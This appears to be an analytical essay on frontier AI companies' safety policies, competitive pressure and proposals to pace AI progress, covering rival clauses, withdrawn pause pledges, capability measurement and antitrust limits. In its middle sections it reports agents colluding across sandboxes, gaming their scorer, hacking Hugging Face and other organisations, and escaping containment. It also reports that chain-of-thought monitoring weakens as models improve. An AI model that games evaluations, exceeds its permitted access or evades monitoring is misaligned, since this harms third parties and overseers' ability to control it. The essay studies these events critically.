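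### OpenAI's rival clause

The evidence about AI companies consists mostly of promises and changes to those promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company tests models for dangerous capabilities and decides which safeguards they need. Under the April 2025 version, a model has "High" capability if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it opens up a new one. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

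The policy also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a type of danger if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI says it must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information that supports this claim.

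The argument for such a clause has merit. If a rival's model already gives anyone who asks detailed help with a cyberattack, attackers will use that model when OpenAI's refuses, so the refusal inconveniences honest customers and protects almost nobody. The argument is weaker when the danger is that a model acts against its developer's wishes, because a second uncontrollable system is still dangerous when one already exists.

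The conditions also allow safeguards to weaken gradually. If one developer drops its safeguards, a second could lower its own to just above that level, and a third could then justify lowering its safeguards too. Each might honestly judge that its own step adds little to the overall risk, although together the steps add a lot. Requiring each company to stay above its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but doesn't set a fixed minimum for the industry.

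A less noticed part of the same policy lets rivals affect OpenAI's decisions without a formal change to the rules. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other evidence, the risk that other companies' models already create. The rival clause's conditions, including the announcement, apply only when OpenAI adjusts its requirements.

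Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers. Competition is the reason for the clause, since it applies only when a rival acts. But the clause only permits OpenAI to weaken a safeguard, and doesn't show that OpenAI has ever done so.

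Some of the other changes OpenAI made in April 2025 have less to do with rivals. According to Fortune, the company stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Nothing in this explanation points to a competitor, though a company under commercial pressure might welcome having one fewer test to run. Critics who attribute every loosened rule to a race would be going beyond the evidence.

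The same caution applies to the time developers spend on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. The protein study would lead one to expect this from a company with more rivals than before. However, OpenAI had also automated many of its tests, and an automated test can do in hours what once took people weeks. The shorter reviews therefore don't establish that competition made OpenAI less careful. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know whether the shorter reviews missed dangers that longer ones would have found.

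### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's case is the clearest, because the company itself named competition as a reason for dropping a safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each would need. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

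Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. In *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, Shapero (2026) reported that the company complained that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks it had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, it also said that the American government now put competitiveness and growth first and that safety had made little headway at the federal level. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

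This is the reasoning of a player in an assurance game, one that will hold back only if it trusts the others to do the same. A company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons would say the same thing, but two facts make the stated reason more credible. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal essay about the change, Anthropic had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones, so it did not invent this reason in 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

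OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore each made part of their safety policy depend on what rivals do. That is strong evidence that competition affects what developers are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about how carefully they behave, because a company can promise less and still take more care, or the reverse. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with other duties, including a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. Nine months after dropping the pledge, the company postponed pretraining its next model, although no promise to pause required it to.

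The loss of the promise still matters, because rivals who might hold back need to know what Anthropic will do. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the 20 months to May 2025 and then five between February and July 2026. Some of those revisions may have made the policy stricter, but rivals can't rely much on a promise that one company can rewrite every month or two.

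### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition pushes companies towards lower standards, but he argues that it can also raise them and that Anthropic exists partly to make this happen. In his second essay on pacing, he describes two ways a careful company can raise standards, besides attracting recruits and customers. It can publish new safety techniques, which rivals can then use at less cost than inventing their own. It can also publish detailed analyses of its risks, which help the public and lawmakers supervise the whole industry.

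Amodei draws on his own experience of hiring to describe the effect on recruits. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a particular practice. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees something similar with customers and the press, and thinks observers underestimate these effects because nobody directs them.

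The commercial pressure that makes companies cut corners could plausibly also make them more careful. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a developer that loses several of them over the same safety concern has a commercial reason to change, even if it doesn't care about safety for its own sake.

At least one important practice did spread. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A second example may be the use of embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei points out that the White House Accord then recommended similar steps to the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the Accord also came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave everyone involved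 their own reasons to support such steps.

The practices that spread were ones a company can adopt without falling behind. Writing a safety policy takes staff time, and admitting an evaluator means giving up some secrecy. Anthropic would have lost its place in the race by keeping its promise to stop training, and it withdrew that promise, partly because rivals had made no similar commitment. So the race to the top seems to work best where caution does little to weaken a company's competitive position. It also had its most durable success when governments turned voluntary policies into law, since a company can't abandon a legal duty just because its competitors are gaining on it. This may be why Amodei believes in leading by example but also asks for legislation.

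His evidence is also limited because it is one chief executive's account of his own company, and nobody can observe what the other developers would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic must show that they fit its culture, so they may praise a practice they hardly care about. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

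Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic induces other developers to race towards superintelligence as well as towards higher standards. To lead by example, the company builds models that compete with the best in the world, and rivals respond by building better ones. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low for the dangers ahead. If he is right about that, the race will speed up and the added precautions still won't be enough.

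Amodei concedes much of the point about speed. He writes that a leading company pulls the others up with more force, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made mistakes in handling this tension, and that it has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is more mixed, and that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

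Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that a company needn't be first for its example to count. Amodei says the effect is weaker from behind, while Mowshowitz sees the fact that it works from behind at all as a reason not to push for the lead. They disagree about how much more influence a company gains by being first. If recruits and customers would respect a careful company in second place nearly as much, Anthropic could give up the lead and stop setting the pace for everyone else without losing much of its power to raise standards. If recruits and customers mostly go to the company with the best model, a more cautious Anthropic would soon have fewer imitators, and the company that replaced it in first place might set a worse example.

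## Is AI progress outrunning the understanding of it?

For safety purposes, understanding an AI system means being able to predict what it can do, explain why it acts as it does and tell whether its safeguards will hold. A developer can have one of these abilities without the others. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. Similarly, a developer that can't explain a model's behaviour relies on tests, but tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

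The claim that AI progress is outrunning understanding compares two speeds, but researchers can measure only the growth in capability. The evidence about understanding comes from failed forecasts, behaviour that went unnoticed and the judgement of people who work with the systems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he feared nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising this fast, MyJoyOnline reported.

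### Predicting what a system can do

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely used measure of capability called the time horizon. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, records how long skilled people take to complete each one, and then has a model attempt them. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, so it is far from dependable on tasks of that length.

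The time horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *METR time horizons*, a commentary on METR's update of January 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

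METR can't test that forecast properly, because its tasks are too easy for the best models. In May 2026 it estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks, and in June it said that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust either. METR can reliably estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only if the model fails enough of the tasks. Otherwise the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to make, because a skilled person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

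Other measures of AI capability are still useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four such measures and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

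AI progress is easier to measure than to forecast. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR estimated in November that one leading developer was progressing about twice as fast as before, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong. The estimate didn't surprise Mowshowitz, so the speed-up was foreseeable, but a government that had asked well-informed specialists for a forecast could easily have got a bad one.

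### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident shows that a developer can fail to foresee, or even notice, what its own systems do. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking problems, some of which had no solution. Each agent had its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else, but about 1,200 agents began to communicate through a message board that nobody had authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole set of problems. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats.

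The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, grew out of that effort. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how the agents divided up the work of studying the scoring system, and how breaking into Hugging Face became part of their research. About 700 agents took part, and some accepted failure on their own task so that the group could learn something.

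OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By then, the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising. They had also entered a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported.

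OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, and they spent six days at the company's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could pass a test. That motive is worrying because developers routinely give agents goals and scores.

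The investigators were open about the limits of their work. OpenAI set the investigation's terms and restricted it to the week of the attack. The agents left far too much text for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called this AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The team noticed no lies by GPT-5.6 Sol but wasn't confident it would have caught one.

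The investigation also did not settle why training had produced agents that behave like this. METR has since called for independent inquiries into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models again in similar situations, search the training data for earlier episodes of the same kind and interview staff. Ideally they would also remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. These are ordinary scientific experiments that mainly require time and access.

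The incident is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave when they book flights or write reports, because these agents were taking hacking tests. It also doesn't show that competition was to blame, since a developer with no rivals might have missed the message board too. But Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at companies other than OpenAI, including Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was a major warning and might be the last.

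### Safeguards that weaken as models improve

The sandboxes failed as a safeguard. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), developers can no longer guarantee that agents won't work together to escape from a test, and researchers doubt that tighter security alone will prevent another failure.

Another safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. If an agent writes that it plans to cheat, a person or a second model can stop it. This depends on the model doing its important thinking in words. In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI acknowledged that its models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained that advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The admission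 is credible because companies rarely exaggerate the weaknesses of their own safeguards, though OpenAI was also arguing for common safety standards at the time.

Monitoring best supports the claim that AI progress is outrunning understanding. Forecasts and explanations are improving, though perhaps too slowly. But a gain in capability can make developers lose knowledge they already had from monitoring, because a model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning is more efficient and harder to monitor.

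Understanding is advancing in some areas. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has built a test called Siren, which places agents in 26 sandboxes with various temptations to escape, to study which conditions make escape more likely. Results like these could help developers estimate beforehand the risk of incidents that would otherwise surprise them, such as the one in July.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

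Developers publish several figures on how much AI contributes to building better AI. All of them are self-reported, and most describe activity rather than progress. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems. It reported in *When AI builds itself* that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that by August Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, though people still supervised it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers put in.

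The most dramatic numbers come from staff surveys. Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR collected the answers, but they are still employees' guesses about their own productivity. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to a similar survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

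Even if the answers were right, progress wouldn't be 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes half the work on a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The project then takes 54 per cent of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic without payment from the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

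Part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or those models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals.

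The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, through different reasoning that 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and large runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Once Ord allows for the jump, the remaining trend is much less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the main part of METR's reasoning that the public can see, but not the main reason for its conclusion.

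That reply is hard to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can check part of the argument that Anthropic sped up, but they mostly have to trust METR about the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

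Competition is partly responsible for this gap in public knowledge. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may well be right about the danger, but competition then keeps the public from seeing facts it needs to judge how fast AI is advancing.

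Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress through AI-assisted research as an important threshold. In August the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold on its own. A company selling shares has an incentive to report fast progress, but it also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors, so the statement deserves more weight than a blog post would.

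AI progress would sustain itself only if each improvement sped up research enough to bring the next one at least as quickly, even as the easy ideas ran out. Research that doubles in speed and then stays at that speed doesn't meet this condition. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to make progress self-sustaining. METR's November estimate is compatible with their finding, since METR also thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration within a year and couldn't rule out much faster progress within six months. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei also thinks that AI can't yet build its successor without human help but may be able to soon.

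### Would extra time help?

Amodei argues for more time because he thinks today's models, unlike those of 2023, are worth studying. He compares studying alignment risks in the earlier models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. According to The Indian Express, he would use the time to improve alignment, testing, day-to-day operations and interpretability (the science of working out what happens inside a model). The unanswered questions about the July incident support his case. Researchers have the misbehaving models and a list of experiments, but have not had enough time or access to run the experiments.

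His comparison also gives opponents of pacing an argument. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about the models of 2028 from today's. Safety researchers need frontier models to study, and a delay postpones the ones that matter most. To answer this, supporters of pacing would have to show that researchers keep learning from a model for many months and that the lessons apply to its successors. They could test the second claim now by checking whether a fix developed on one generation still works on the next. Their opponents would have to show that the most dangerous faults appear only in models nobody has built yet. The July incident is partial evidence against that, because serious faults have already appeared and nobody has fully explained them.

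A delay could also make the next step larger. Suppose a developer's stock of chips doubles every year and each new model uses all of it. If the developer stops training for two years but keeps buying chips, its next model can use four times the computing power of the last one, and nobody will have studied a model of intermediate size. Ideas for better training methods would also accumulate during the pause. Ord's point about one-off jumps makes this more worrying, because a much bigger training run can bring a sudden gain in ability.

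The objection that unused chips would pile up and then be used all at once is stronger against a pause that ends abruptly than against pacing, which limits the size of each step. Supporters of pacing would still have to show that the limit would hold when developers have idle chips and strongly want to use them. For the objection to succeed, its proponents would have to show that developers would save their chips for one large leap instead of using them in the meantime to serve paying customers.

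The hardest objection to assess is that AI can do safety research itself. If so, better models can do better safety research, and slowing down delays that help along with the danger. The Hugging Face investigation supports both sides. The team couldn't have analysed the record in the time available without GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model tended to accept the suspects' accounts.

AI may speed up capability research more than safety research because capability results are easier to check. A benchmark gives a quick score, while a convincing but wrong answer in safety research can go unnoticed. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so nobody has to trust Claude. No such checker exists for the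 claim that a model is safe. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that automation also reduces human oversight, until people only read the results and reports that AIs produce.

People who want to rely on AI systems to do safety research have to show that humans can catch the systems' mistakes, including deliberate ones, and that safety work would speed up at least as much as capability work. Supporters of pacing have to show that a slower schedule wouldn't deprive safety researchers of the tools they need. Anthropic's current practice suggests one way to keep those tools available. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it bars that model from research on future models but lets it do safety work. The company hasn't shown that two weeks are enough to find out whether the model can be trusted with that work.

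## Can companies slow down without a binding law?

Anthropic's decision to keep a new model out of capability research for two weeks is voluntary. Whether such steps can slow a whole industry depends largely on what each developer expects its rivals to do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely. Cooperation here means that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work on the understanding that the others will too, while they still compete in other ways.

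### Five conditions for cooperation

- High trust: each company thinks the others will probably hold back too.
- Shared upside: joint restraint is worth a lot to each company.
- Shared downside: every company does badly if none holds back.
- Low exposure: a company that holds back alone doesn't lose much.
- Low advantage: a company that races while the others hold back doesn't gain much.

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer does better by holding back only if it is more than 75 per cent confident that its rival will too. A 10-point change in any one of the four payoffs can lower that threshold to 50 per cent. The payoff for joint restraint could rise from 80 to 90, the payoff for joint racing could fall from 60 to 50, the payoff for holding back alone could rise from 45 to 55, or the payoff for racing alone could fall from 75 to 65. A policy that makes one of these changes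 can therefore make cooperation easier without increasing trust between developers.

Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because a company can earn trust early and retaliate against a breach later. But they note that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, since one breach might decide it. They also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, as they are now.

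### What companies stopped in 2026

The longest delay of the year came before the summer's incidents, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of the company's motives. The delay applied only to the model's release, so Anthropic could still use Mythos internally.

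In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The total later reached 1,386. The signatories asked for government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that pacing would need (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). They evidently thought those tools didn't exist yet. The letter didn't commit any company to stop anything.

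OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

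Anthropic also cut back that summer. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

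OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI later wrote that it did so "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. News came on 28 September that it was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. By early December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so work on new models must have resumed within about ten weeks. OpenAI rated the newer model "High" for its ability to improve AI, Diario TI reported.

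Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January is the only one of these steps that postponed the start of a new generation of models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. But it continued smaller-scale research, and it had released the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

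Anthropic used the time for work that would be hard to do during a large training run. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and began moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

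Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reports that Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Demis Hassabis had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Customers who wanted a new model that autumn could go to Google while OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The releases don't prove that Google took advantage of its rivals' restraint, because it must have started work on the models earlier.

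### Why these companies held back

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, which made the risks they share easier to see. A developer that learns its controls are worse than it thought has a selfish reason to pause, whatever its rivals do. This could explain why OpenAI stopped twice without any promise from Anthropic or Google.

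The short pauses also limited how far the companies could fall behind their rivals. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half its lead, while a six-month delay would put it well behind. The 15.9 per cent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of Amodei's essay is poor evidence that restraint does a company little harm. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a share-offering document on 26 October, and index funds had to buy the stock on the day of the essay because it was joining a major index.

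*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists less flattering explanations for the companies' caution over the summer. They may have wanted to shut out competitors or control their spending before going public, or they may have run short of computing power. Safety concerns could have played a part too. The share-offering document is some evidence that Anthropic did postpone pretraining, but it doesn't establish why.

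The 14-day bar on using new models for capability research exposes Anthropic to even less risk. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so the company loses only two weeks of the new model's extra help. Amodei describes the bar as an experiment and a first step towards a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

Trust was the condition most clearly missing. OpenAI complained in November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all endorsed pacing in September, but they could do that without slowing their own development.

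### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposes common standards to deal with this problem. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

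OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

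On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a perplexity score they won't pass until they have, for example, a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought. Researchers have used perplexity to compare models since GPT-2, and it stays informative after models get nearly everything right on ordinary benchmarks. Pachocki also thinks the most surprising new abilities come from better pretraining, which perplexity tracks directly. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. He wants a limit because he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

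Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies, because developers test their models on different text and train them on different mixtures of data. OpenAI's published scores measure how well its models predict the company's internal code, which outsiders can't use to check the scores. A developer that trained on a lot of similar code could score better without having a more intelligent model.

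Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that the −log p values add up to 200 for each. If one model divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although neither model is better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but not the effect of different training data.

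Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, and their time horizon, as measured by METR, rose from minutes to hours. A limit based only on perplexity and set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, still thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because developers are learning to get more from the same number of chips.

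The proposal lacks the parts that would make it binding. As Constantin points out, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman himself called it a "high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement, suggesting an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities, backed by an international body that could inspect systems and require audits.

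### The antitrust obstacle

Even if developers agreed on a limit, the agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors plainly agree to fix prices or restrict output, courts condemn the agreement without examining its effects in detail. They judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement not to build a better product could fall into either group.

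Good intentions don't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition in AI is dangerous.

The cooperation that Askell and colleagues recommend is easier to defend than a capability limit. Companies would agree on a level of care but still compete in research and development, whereas a capability limit restricts that competition directly. Askell and colleagues also recommend joint work on safety problems, as long as it promotes competition and complies with antitrust law.

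American law lets companies lobby jointly for legislation, and each can pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan to cooperate. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and to bodies that set standards, but doesn't clearly cover an agreement to do less research. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. For a lasting slowdown, a new exemption from Congress would be safer than relying on a broad reading of either law. A law that imposed the limit itself would make an agreement between companies unnecessary, and would also bind those that refused to join.

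The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would benefit Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of newcomers. A limit on the most capable models wouldn't stop a weaker company from catching up, and might help it. But the limit would stop that company from overtaking the leaders, so they would have less to fear from a newcomer with a better method. Expensive compliance rules could also make catching up harder. The objection is therefore a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the limits.

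### Checking promises from the inside

A developer that promises to hold back needs a way to prove it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day bar.

Embedded evaluators could check such claims. With access like an employee's, they could look at a computing cluster's records to see when a training run began, or search internal messages for signs that researchers had used a new model too early. Rivals would need to believe the evaluator's report that the company had kept its promise, but they wouldn't need to see its methods. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to admitting them too.

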